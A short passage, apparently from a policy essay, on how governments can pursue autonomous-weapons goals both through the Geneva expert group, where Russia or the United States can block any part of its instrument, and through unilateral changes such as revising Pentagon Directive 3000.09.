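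Governments can also pursue the two aims in different places. The expert group in Geneva has until 2028 to produce its instrument, and either Russia or the United States can block any part of it. But the Pentagon can change Directive 3000.09 without any other country's consent, and other militaries can do the same with their own rules.
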